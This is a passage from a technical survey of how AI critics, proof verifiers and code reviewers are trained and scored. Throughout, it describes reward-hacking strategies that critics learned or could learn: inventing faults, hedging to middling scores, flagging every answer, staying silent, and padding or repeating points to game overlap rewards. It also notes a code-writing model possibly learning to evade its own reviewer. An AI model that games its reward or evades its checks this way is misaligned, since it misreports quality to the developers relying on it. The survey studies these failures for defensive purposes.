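With the new reward, the average rating of the critic's critiques on proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of critiques had something wrong with them, and an average of 0.96 means that 4% to 8% did. Critiques that named no faults could get 1 without being tested, so flawed critiques were probably more common among those that did name faults. For example, if half of the critiques had named no faults and got 1, the others would have averaged 0.70 before the change and 0.92 after it.

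However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had just been trained to get high ratings from it. As with Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, we would expect the ratings to rise whether or not the critiques improved. Because the proofs were new, the critic can't have memorized their ratings. Its score accuracy didn't change, so it probably didn't just approve more flawed proofs either. But it could still have raised its ratings by naming fewer faults, or by describing invented faults in ways that the meta-verifier tends to accept.

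Expert ratings of critiques from before and after the change would settle the matter. Shao and colleagues had experts rate critiques to train the meta-verifier, but they don't report this comparison. Encouragingly, they report that when the finished model failed to solve a competition problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof, but they don't give a count.

A grader from another developer would be better than the meta-verifier, but it could share its weaknesses. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*) entered a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their own critics and a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both estimated its total at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30, and the difference came entirely from two problems that both sets of models had scored too high.

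### Scoring new proofs automatically

As DeepSeek's model learned to write better proofs, the critic needed harder examples, and experts took longer to score them. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced the experts with an automatic procedure.

1. The critic writes *n* critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault *m* times. A critique counts as confirmed if most of these assessments support it.
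3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are confirmed, the proof receives that score. If none of the critiques reports a genuine fault, the proof receives 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Requiring several confirmations keeps a correct proof from losing marks over one convincing invented fault. Suppose the critic writes 64 critiques of a correct proof, and each has a 1% chance of containing an invented fault that the meta-verifier confirms. If one confirmation were enough, 47% of correct proofs would lose marks, compared with 13% if two were required and about 3% if three were.

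This calculation assumes that the critiques err independently, but they all come from the same model. If the model can't detect a flaw, all 64 critiques will miss it, the proof will receive a score of 1, and the next critic will learn to approve similar proofs. Moshkov and colleagues found such a flaw when they tested three versions of Nemotron as critics. One proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, yet each version gave it full marks all eight times. Shao and colleagues say their automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment in checks, but they give no figure.

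### Hedged scores

The reward also permits two strategies that do not require the critic to invent anything. The first is hedging. This possibility follows from the formula for R_score, but DeepSeek's team does not report seeing it.

If the three scores are equally common, a critic that always predicts 0.5 gets two-thirds of the maximum reward without reading a proof. It earns 1 on a third of the proofs and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.67. A critic that always predicts 0 earns 1, 0.5 and 0 equally often, for an average of 0.5.

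A critic that does read the proofs has the same incentive whenever it is unsure. Let *p*₀, *p*ₘ and *p*₁ be the probabilities it gives to expert scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its expected rewards are:

- *p*₀ + *p*ₘ/2 for predicting 0
- 1/2 + *p*ₘ/2 for predicting 0.5
- *p*₁ + *p*ₘ/2 for predicting 1

The critic's best prediction is the median of its probability distribution, which is 0.5 unless it assigns more than half the probability to 0 or to 1. Suppose it assigns a 45% probability to a step being a fatal error, 45% to the step being fine and 10% to it being a minor error. Predicting 0.5 is the least likely to be right, but it earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.50 for predicting 0 or 1. The reader then sees a score that means "generally correct", even though the critic's evidence suggests that the proof is either completely correct or fatally flawed.

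Meta-verification may not stop this hedging. To justify a 0.5, the critic needs only a minor error or an omitted detail, and almost every written proof omits some detail. If the meta-verifier accepts a true nitpick, hedging earns as much reward as it did before.

A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would remove the advantage of hedging. The critic would do best by reporting the score it thought most likely, and always predicting 0.5 would earn only 0.33 on average. But scoring a perfect proof as worthless would earn the same 0 as missing by one level. A developer could also ask the critic for the probability of each score and grade those probabilities.

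### Flagging everything

The other strategy is to call every answer wrong, which works when most of the training answers are wrong. Suppose the critic judges each answer either right or wrong, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict, and 90% of the answers contain an error. A critic that calls every answer wrong earns 0.9 on average without reading any of them. A critic that catches 80% of the wrong answers and approves 80% of the right ones earns less, at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

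A capable critic can do slightly better by combining its evidence with the base rate. It should approve an answer only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. Few answers will meet this threshold, so even a good critic will flag nearly everything.

A critic scored on its verdict can earn reward on most answers by flagging everything if developers plant errors in most of the training answers. OpenAI planted errors this way for CriticGPT, but CriticGPT's reward came from human ratings of the critique. Anyone who reused such data with a verdict reward would need to add many correct answers. Meta-verification helps only partly. It would withhold reward when the critic invents a fault in a flawed answer, but the critic would still lose very little reward by flagging correct answers, because they are rare.

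*RL Tango* (2025) trains a critic alongside the model whose mathematics it checks. The model is mostly wrong at first, and the critic "quickly collapses" to calling every solution incorrect. Yang and colleagues saw the same collapse in *Critique to Verify* when about 75% of the training answers were wrong.

GRPO makes this collapse hard to escape. When all the critiques of an answer give the same verdict, every advantage from that verdict is zero, even if the verdict is wrong, so training doesn't push a critic that has stopped approving anything to start again.

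### Balancing the data and the rewards

The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which solved the problem for Yang and colleagues. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains models to check answers to scientific questions, also balances the data so the model can't rely on how common each label is.

Let *a* be the chance that the critic approves a right answer and *b* the chance that it approves a wrong one. With equal numbers of each, the average reward is

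½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

The reward rises only when the critic gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it only becomes more lenient or more strict, *a* and *b* move together and the reward doesn't rise. *CoVerRL* (2026) analyses the case where both answers are to the same question, and likens this balanced training to teaching the model to prefer the right answer over the wrong one.

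Having equal numbers of right and wrong answers across the dataset is not enough if the question reveals the likely verdict. Suppose half the problems are hard, with 90% of their answers wrong, and half are easy, with 90% right. The dataset is balanced, but a critic that looks only at the question can still earn an average reward of 0.9. *Heimdall* (2025) leaves out problems for which every sampled solution was right or every one was wrong, because they might teach the critic to be optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones. This filter still keeps a problem with nine wrong solutions and one right one. RefCritic handles such problems better by keeping at most one right and one wrong answer per problem.

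*RL Tango* keeps the unbalanced data but reweights it, multiplying each critique's advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in its class. If 90 answers are wrong and 10 are right, each right answer counts three times as much as each wrong one. The correction is only partial, since the wrong answers together still count three times as much as the right ones. The imbalance also shrinks as the model writing the answers learns to solve more problems. The weighting has to take effect early because it can't revive a critic that has already collapsed, whose advantages are all zero. The finished critic had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, where flagging or approving everything scores zero, compared with 32.6 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size.

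A verdict reward can also encourage a critic to approve too much. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its proof critics were permissive at first and that their approvals were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate an error. Standard GRPO gives every text the same total weight, so each word counts for more in a short text. For an equal reward, each word of a 200-word approval gets ten times the weight of each word of a 2,000-word rejection. Giving every word equal weight instead made the critics long-winded and repetitive, so the team used a mixture of the two weightings.

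The same team found that training rewarded some critiques with broken reasoning because their verdicts happened to be right. These critiques repeated phrases, interrupted themselves or jumped to a verdict. Once they appeared, severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. The team added a model that cancels the reward when it detects these symptoms. That model does not check the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented fault would pass.

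### False alarms on correct proofs

The clearest measurements of false alarms come from Kong and colleagues, who also trained a critic. They tested each version on 94 proofs held back from training. The first trained version earned reward for its verdict alone, and the second also earned reward for its reasons. The later versions add further changes to the second. The last column gives *d′*, the measure of discriminability from signal detection theory, calculated from the other two columns.

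| Version | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 |
| With more expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 |
| With more correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight critiques all approve | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 |

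Training on verdicts alone caught more errors, but it also raised false alarms by more than 10 points. *d′* hardly moved, so most of the change came from greater strictness. Rewarding the reasons improved error detection by 4.8 points without adding false alarms. This supports meta-verification, but on a test of this size the difference is fewer than five proofs. The meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it could read the experts' notes on each proof. With those notes, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

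Changing the mixture of proofs mattered much more than changing the reward. Adding difficult, mostly flawed proofs made the critic reject 43.2% of valid proofs, with no gain in *d′*. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs then cut that rate by more than half and lowered error detection by less than 3 points. The team made these correct proofs by having models repair flawed ones following the experts' suggestions, then checked the results with two stronger models. A flawed proof and its repaired version may differ in only a few lines, which probably helped the critic learn what makes an error matter.

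Critics can reject valid proofs without inventing faults. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the main benchmark, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. A meta-verifier that checked only whether the omission existed would have confirmed many of these complaints, so it also has to judge whether the fault justifies rejecting the proof.

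How a developer combines several critiques can matter as much as how the critic was trained. The system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the Olympiad accepted a proof only if all 16 critiques gave it full marks. On 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases and labelled correct or incorrect by the jury of outside models, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 12 of the 16 approvals lowered false rejections to 30.9% but raised false acceptances to 25.4%. The strict rule suited their system because it could still improve a proof it had rejected, whereas accepting an incorrect one ended the search.

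## Paying only for objections that hold up, late 2025: outside checks and the cost of false alarms

A critic rewarded for correct verdicts can earn that reward even when it invents its reasons. DeepSeek's meta-verification dealt with this by training another model to check the reasons. A stricter approach tests each objection against something outside the models, such as an encyclopedia or a running program. RLAC, a training method from November 2025, rewards a critic only when such a check confirms its objection. OpenAI's code reviewer, which the company described a month later, has to satisfy working engineers, who lose time to every false alarm.

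### A round of RLAC

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train an actor and a critic against each other. The name stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every check that anyone could apply, so a single failed check is enough to reject it. The critic's job is to find that check. If *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) is 1 when answer *y* to question *x* passes check *c*, and 0 when it fails, training aims for

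max over actors, min over critics, of E[*R*(*x*, *y*, *c*)].

When the actor writes short biographies, a round goes like this:

1. The actor writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic makes four separate attempts to find a false statement in each. An attempt consists of a brief reason, a sentence number and the suspect claim in at most eight words.
3. An outside validator confirms that the numbered sentence really makes the claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
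4. If the claim is there and is false, the critic earns 1 and the actor 0. Otherwise the critic earns 0.
5. Training makes each model more likely to write its successful texts than its failed ones. The team used DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a reward model.

For programs, the critic writes a test input without the expected result. The validator runs the input through a reference program, which neither model can see, and then through the actor's program. For the `/safedir` function, the critic would only need to submit `/safedir_old/keys.txt`. The reference program returns False and the actor's returns True, so the critic earns its reward.

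One of the paper's examples is a program that resizes a drawing. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty canvas, which the program handles correctly. After training, the critic tested it on a filled canvas and exposed a bug that erases the drawing when it is resized.

### Results and checks saved

The table compares RLAC with methods that check every fact in a biography or run all the tests supplied with a programming problem. Text scores are the share of facts that are correct, and code scores are average percentages over several benchmarks.

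| Task | Before training | Check everything | RLAC | Checks, everything | Checks, RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sentence biographies | 0.696 | 0.786 | 0.796 | 168,735 | 38,400 |
| Eight-sentence biographies | 0.653 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 438,949 | 76,800 |
| Medical conditions | 0.909 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 524,329 | 76,800 |
| Code | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 7.86 million | 192,000 |

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and RLAC checks at most four of them, so the saving grows with the length of the text. Part of the saving on code comes from using fewer problems, since RLAC used about 2,000 and the other method about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran 96 tests instead of roughly 357.

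In three repeats with a smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 on the longer biographies, compared with 0.793 for checking everything, and the scores varied little between repeats. Its advantage on code is only 0.7 points.

These scores describe the actor, and the critic's own record is more modest. Late in training, about 60% of the facts it objected to were correct, so most of its objections were false alarms. The critic has to name a fault every time, even as faults become rare. It is still much better than chance, because a random guess would hit a false fact only 11% to 18% of the time in the trained actors' longer biographies.

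### Why padding and bluffing earn nothing

The validator reads only the suspect claim or the test input, not the critic's reason for objecting, so extra sentences, compliments and a confident tone can't affect the reward. A hedge gives the validator nothing to check, and the critic can't flag everything because each attempt names one fault and is scored separately.

Bluffing fails because a strong objection doesn't make a correct fact wrong. Without the check on the numbered sentence, though, the critic could easily cheat by attributing an obvious falsehood to the biography, such as a wrong birthplace that the actor never mentioned, and the validator would confirm that the claim was false. Wu and colleagues added the check to prevent this.

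The critic's only penalty for a wrong objection is losing the chance to make a right one. If an answer has no errors, all four attempts earn 0, with no better text for comparison, so the critic learns nothing from raising a false alarm. That is acceptable in training, where a machine reads every objection.

### What an RLAC critic can still exploit

The critic is trained to find facts the validator will reject, including true facts it rejects by mistake. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 5% of true facts. The larger trained actor's biographies each contain about 24 true facts and 3 false ones, so the critic could earn reward for an average of 1.2 true facts per biography, in addition to the false ones. If the actor improved until only one of the 27 facts was false, more than half of the facts that earned reward would be true.

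As an extreme test, the team replaced the validator's decisions with random ones. The actor ended up slightly worse than before training, falling from 0.619 to 0.607, so training needs a working validator. Random errors give a critic no pattern to learn, so a consistent error, such as rejecting true facts that Wikipedia omits, would be easier to exploit, but the paper does not test one.

In the code experiments, a small model wrote the reference programs, and the team kept those that passed the dataset's tests. These programs can still be wrong on unusual inputs. The critic could also submit an input that the task was not meant to allow, on which two acceptable programs differ. References written by GPT-4o gave almost the same final score, 56.5 instead of 56.6, so the results do not depend on one model's mistakes.

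The critic can also exploit the reward by reporting trivial faults. It earns as much for catching a wrong middle name as for catching a wrong cause of death, and as much for finding a crash on an empty list as for finding a wrong answer to an ordinary request. The critic is instructed to report the most clearly verifiable error, which may not be the most serious one.

Such validators cannot catch some faults. A biography can contain only true statements and still leave out what made the person famous. The actor can also exploit this gap, raising its share of correct facts by writing less. With a fixed critic, that share was 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a critic that kept learning, but the actor wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing, where someone would first have to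 build a validator for faults like these.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained their reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models that also write code. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The team has said it aimed to reduce incorrect and unimportant comments, but it has not published the reward it used.

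The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision to earn engineers' trust, because engineers will switch off or ignore a noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. Users can shift the balance with instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. CriticGPT's developers had met the same trade-off between caught bugs and false claims, and left open which balance was best.

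Earlier reviewers usually saw only the diff, the list of changed lines. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When the team let it search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. With the repository, a reviewer can look up how the rest of the program uses a changed function, and running the code can confirm or rule out a suspected problem before the reviewer reports it.

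More context does not always help. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. When shown only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse as Kumar added surrounding code. This result may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI's reviewer chooses what to look up, whereas Kumar gave the models a fixed set of context.

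*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a feature that lets teams give the reviewer knowledge that isn't in the code, through rules such as "keep this message name, because another service listens for it". In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find when it had the rules, and 58.3% when it didn't. Broad rules easily caused false alarms, so the tests also included harmless changes that the reviewer should leave alone.

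### When a comment is worth raising

Setting the value of a finding to zero in the team's formula gives the break-even point. A comment is worth raising when

P(correct) > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*),

where *S* is the cost saved, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the extra cost of a false alarm.

Checking a comment can be slow. In a talk, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code, then investigating for an hour and finding that the reviewer was right. Suppose a bug would take eight hours to repair after release, a comment about it takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes ten more minutes. The comment is worth making only if its probability of being right is above (60 + 10) / (480 + 10), or about 14%. If the reviewer attaches a failing test that takes two minutes to run, this threshold falls to 2.4%. For a bug that would take only an hour to repair, the hour-long check raises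 the threshold to 100%, so the comment is never worth making.

A reviewer with good evidence can therefore raise less certain objections, but it needs an accurate estimate of how likely each one is to be right. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) tells the model to avoid minor comments and to give each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, with an optional priority from 0 to 3. Filtering findings by confidence will let false alarms through if the scores are too high and hide real bugs if they are too low.

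### A reviewer that learns to say little

RLAC's critic has to object, but a code reviewer can stay silent, and a large penalty for false alarms can make silence its best strategy. Suppose a correct comment earns 1, a wrong one loses 4 and silence earns 0. Commenting then has a positive expected reward only when the reviewer is more than 80% sure. If 30% of its comments are right early in training, each one loses 2.5 on average, and the quickest way to raise the reward is to stop commenting. Under GRPO, a reviewer that is always silent would then be stuck, like the critics that called every answer wrong.

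There is no sign that OpenAI's reviewer collapsed in this way, as it comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. CRITIC-R1 had a milder version of the problem. Its heavy penalty for false alarms nearly halved the share of errors it caught.

Some measurements don't show the bugs a critic misses by staying silent. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that end up in the final code, and counts a review without suggestions as perfectly precise. This is reasonable when the code is fine. But if a bot said nothing about 90 of 100 pull requests, and developers accepted half its suggestions on each of the other ten, its average precision would be 95%, even if it had missed a bug in all 90. OpenHands also measures recall, which would reveal these misses only where another reviewer had suggested the fix.

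*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what short reviews miss. The researchers had AI agents review 1,000 pull requests, drawn from 98 open-source projects, that each contained a bug people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. When only the first comment counted, the gap was 3.5 points. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review and Opus 4.8 fewer than three, so much of the newer model's lead came from comments that the older one never made. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many of the extra comments wasted a reader's time.

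### What approval by developers measures

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, where it reviews every pull request, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. These figures suggest that many of its comments are useful, but they don't measure what it misses, because they cover only the comments it wrote.

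Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, show that a reviewer can miss most known bugs even when most of its comments are judged useful. They tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known bug, and had AI judges assess the comments. The judges found 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems caught about a third. Two of these caught almost the same number of bugs, but their usefulness scores differed by 17 points. Some of Gemini's other comments may have identified real bugs that the benchmark had not recorded, but its usefulness score alone would not have shown a developer how many known bugs it missed.

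Approval also depends on what a reviewer comments about. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, while only 18.1% of Copilot's did. Copilot more often suggested a different approach or better documentation. Developers can easily accept a wording change in a code comment, but may need an hour to check a claim about faulty logic, so the reviewer that finds the most serious problems could have the lowest approval rate.

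Whether a comment was marked as resolved doesn't prove whether it was right. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Another 112 concerned deliberate design decisions, and 67 involved incorrect suggestions.

Trębacz suggests using such reactions as a further training signal, but warns that this could favour what is easy to measure. In the study, comments that included a code change were the most likely to be resolved, while long or complex comments were less likely to be. A critic trained on resolutions might therefore learn to supply fixes, as with the correction rewards of 2023 to 2025, and to favour small problems with simple repairs.

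### Noise and missed bugs in independent studies

AI reviewers outside OpenAI can be very noisy. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on. In 60.2% of these, at most 30% of the comments raised a critical or important issue. For 12 of the 13 reviewers, the average share of such comments was below 60%.

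The study classified comments by keywords, such as those for crashes and security flaws, so it could miss a serious problem described in other words. It also linked noise to abandonment without measuring noise in the pull requests that succeeded. Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests reviewed only by automated reviewers and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people, but people may have spent their time on the more promising ones.

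Missed bugs are becoming less common, though this depends on the code. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Results were up to 25.5% lower on private code at one large company, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents rarely ran code to find the rest. Opus 5 spent most of its turns reading and searching, and ran code in 9.7% of them.

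### When to put recall first

False alarms are worth tolerating when missing an error would do enough harm. Suppose a missed security flaw would create 200 hours of work, each comment takes five minutes to check, and each false alarm wastes another ten. If only one comment in 50 is right, finding the flaw takes a little over 12 hours, including the time wasted on false alarms, which is far less than 200. This calculation assumes that the engineer reads the fiftieth comment as carefully as the first, which few people would do.

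Developers can avoid much of this burden by separating the search for faults from the decision about what to show. Yang and colleagues replaced a prompt that told the reviewer to report only important findings with one that asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. With the new prompt, the reviewer caught 5.8% more bugs and cost 10% more. A system of several cooperating agents caught 4.7% more bugs but cost more than five times as much. Ranking worked because, when a review contained the known bug, the models placed it among the first three comments 89% of the time.

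An outside validator could filter the list further. A 60% error rate is tolerable in a critic like RLAC's if a test run removes its false alarms before anyone reads them. A person still has to check faults that no test can confirm, and a team could reserve that effort for sensitive code. OpenAI's reviewer already allows different instructions for different parts of a repository, so payment code could have a lower threshold than a research notebook.

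Recall matters even more when the code comes from an AI that might learn to avoid the reviewer's objections. OpenAI's reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model, and the team watches for signs that the writer is learning to get past its own checks. So far, the team has found the reviewer similarly effective on code written by Codex and by people, with 46% of its comments on Codex's pull requests leading to changes, compared with 53% on people's. But when the team limited how long the reviewer could think, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. A low rate of comments on AI-written code could mean that the code is good, or that the writer makes mistakes the reviewer tends to miss.

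## Critics scored by agreement with human critiques, 2026: listing everything and repeating points

A developer can't use a program or an encyclopedia to check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an advertisement persuasive, but can compare the critic's reasons with those of a person who judged the same answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a January 2026 paper from a team at Alibaba, describes a reward based on this comparison and two ways critics exploited it.

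The team's critics read a question and two answers, write a critique comparing them, and choose the better one. Developers call such critics generative reward models because they use the critics' choices to reward other models. Such a critic normally earns a reward of 1 for choosing the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise, regardless of its critique.

### Right choices with the wrong reasons

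*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, although B had a gap too. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were that B carried the label "Under 100 Characters", used emojis and separated its options clearly. These reasons matched none of the expert's four points, while those of a stronger model, o3, matched three.

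The Alibaba team measured how common this is on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with people's preferences and written reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each critic's reasons with the human ones. When the critic chose correctly, its critique was still flawed 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter critic that its developers had trained on choices. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. In a similar test on mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came from invalid reasoning.

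A critique counts as "flawed" here if it differs too much from what a person wrote, so the rate depends on the reference and on the model that compares the critique with it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. In that paper, Gemini 3 Pro merged several people's reviews into one reference and then judged the critiques against it.

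Guessing works much better with two options than with many. Suppose a critic finds a sound reason for its choice in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so it chooses correctly 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct choices are guesses. If it had to pick from a thousand possible answers, as in some mathematics problems, guesses would make up about 0.15% of its correct choices.

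Over a long training run, luck averages out, but a shortcut that beats chance still raises the average reward. If people prefer the more detailed answer 60% of the time, a critic that always favors that answer, with a critique such as "B is more detailed", earns 0.6 on average without checking anything else.

Two teams compared critics before and after training on choices alone, and both found that the critics' reasons usually got worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Lai and colleagues trained two models and tested each on three benchmarks. The share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose in five of the six comparisons. For the larger model on HelpSteer3, it rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, while the choices became slightly more accurate.

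### A reward for matching a person

The Alibaba team added a bonus for overlap with the human critique. The critic's reward is

- −1 if its output has the wrong format
- 0 if it chooses the wrong answer
- 1 + λ · R_overlap if it chooses the right one.

R_overlap is 1 if the overlap score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a right choice with a matching critique earns 2, a right choice with a poor critique earns 1, and a guess with a poor critique averages 0.5.

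To choose an overlap score, the team marked 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested how often different automatic methods agreed with those labels. One method asked a model to judge the critique directly. The others compared it with the human critique, using either all its points or only the core ones, those important enough to decide the choice.

| Method | Agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement, GPT-5 mini |
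|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, no human critique | 73% | 49% |
| All points, recall | 94% | 82% |
| All points, F1 | 86% | 78% |
| Core points, recall | 92% | 86% |
| Core points, F1 | 92% | 86% |

The team chose F1 on core points with GPT-5 mini, which was much cheaper than Gemini. Gemini's best score beat its core F1 score by a single critique out of 49, or two percentage points. GPT-5 mini agreed on 42 of the 49, so its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The results clearly support using a human critique for comparison, but they can't show which of the better overlap scores is best.

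The test also can't show which score will stay reliable once critics are trained on it, because no critic had yet learned to raise any of the scores. Recall on all points did best in the test but failed once the team used it as a reward.

### Listing everything

Recall is the share of the human critique's points that the critic also makes. When the team used recall as the reward, the critic learned to make too many points. The reward rose while benchmark performance fell, which is good evidence of a degenerate strategy. The team does not report how long the lists became or how far performance fell.

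Suppose the human critique of the advertisements made two core points, that answer A leaves out the product's name and that it breaks the character limit. A critic that lists twenty points, including those two, has a recall of 1, and so does a critic that makes only those two. But the longer list has a precision of 2/20, so its F1 is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1 = 0.18, far below the threshold.

Developers have had the same problem when using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, to train models to answer questions. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) calls this rubric recall and notes that an answer can score highly on it while containing much poor material. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when strong AI judges applied the rubric, but lost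 when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when a reward adds up criteria, an answer that misses a critical one can recover the lost reward by meeting several easy ones. Under such a reward, a critic could also make up for missing a fatal error by listing enough minor ones.

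### Repeating one point

F1 stopped the long lists, but late in longer training runs the critic learned to repeat the same points. Its critiques became extremely long, the overlap reward rose implausibly, and it chose the right answer less often.

The table shows how this can work with the same two-point human critique if the scoring model counts every repetition as another matching point.

| Critique | Precision | Recall | F1 | Earns the bonus? |
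|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, one of them a match | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.33 | No |
| The same, with the match stated three times | 3/6 | 1/2 | 0.50 | No |
| The same, with the match stated four times | 4/7 | 1/2 | 0.53 | Yes |

The critic still hasn't found the second core point, and its three other claims are no better than before. Repetition can't raise its F1 above 0.67, but under the threshold, 0.53 earns the full bonus. The team's published instructions require the scoring model to count only distinct points. If the original instructions did too, the scoring model must have failed to follow them on long, repetitive critiques.

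Repetition can raise a critic's average reward even if it makes the critic's choices worse. Suppose λ = 1 and the critic chooses correctly 70% of the time, getting the bonus on 40% of those correct choices. Its average reward is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. If repetition lowers its accuracy to 65% but doubles the share of correct choices that get the bonus to 80%, the average rises to 0.65 × 1.8 = 1.17.

### What the team changed

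The scoring model now checks for repetition first and gives an F1 of zero to any critique that makes the same point several times. The team does not report how well this works. A critic could try rewording a repeated point so that it passes as a new one. A good critique might also lose its bonus for restating its main objection at the end.

Counting only core points removes the reward for matching a person's nitpicks. If the person points out a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, the scoring model ignores everything else in that person's critique. However, the scoring model also ignores minor points when it calculates the critic's precision, so a critic could add eighteen nitpicks to the two core points and keep an F1 of 1. A critic that made both core points but also invented three serious faults would have an F1 of 0.57 and still earn the same bonus as a perfect critique.

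The Alibaba team gives no overlap bonus to a critic that chooses the wrong answer. When they removed this rule, overlap with human critiques stopped improving and sometimes declined later in training. Wang and colleagues found a more obvious failure when they rewarded matching reasons and ignored the choice, as their critic began making choices that contradicted its own reasoning. They solved this by multiplying the reward for the choice by the reward for matching reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reasons earns nothing. The Alibaba team adds the two rewards, so the same choice still earns 1.

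The last change deals with the shortage of human critiques, which only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had. The team trained a second model, the meta reward model, on those pairs to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the critique. It supplies the bonus for the remaining pairs. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, trained on mathematicians' ratings, had done a similar job for proofs.

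A fixed meta reward model becomes less accurate as the critic's writing changes, so the team updates it at every training step. Each update uses the critic's latest critiques of pairs that have a human critique, and the model then scores the critiques of the other pairs. In a smaller experiment, half the pairs kept their human critiques and the other half had only people's choices. The figures are average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

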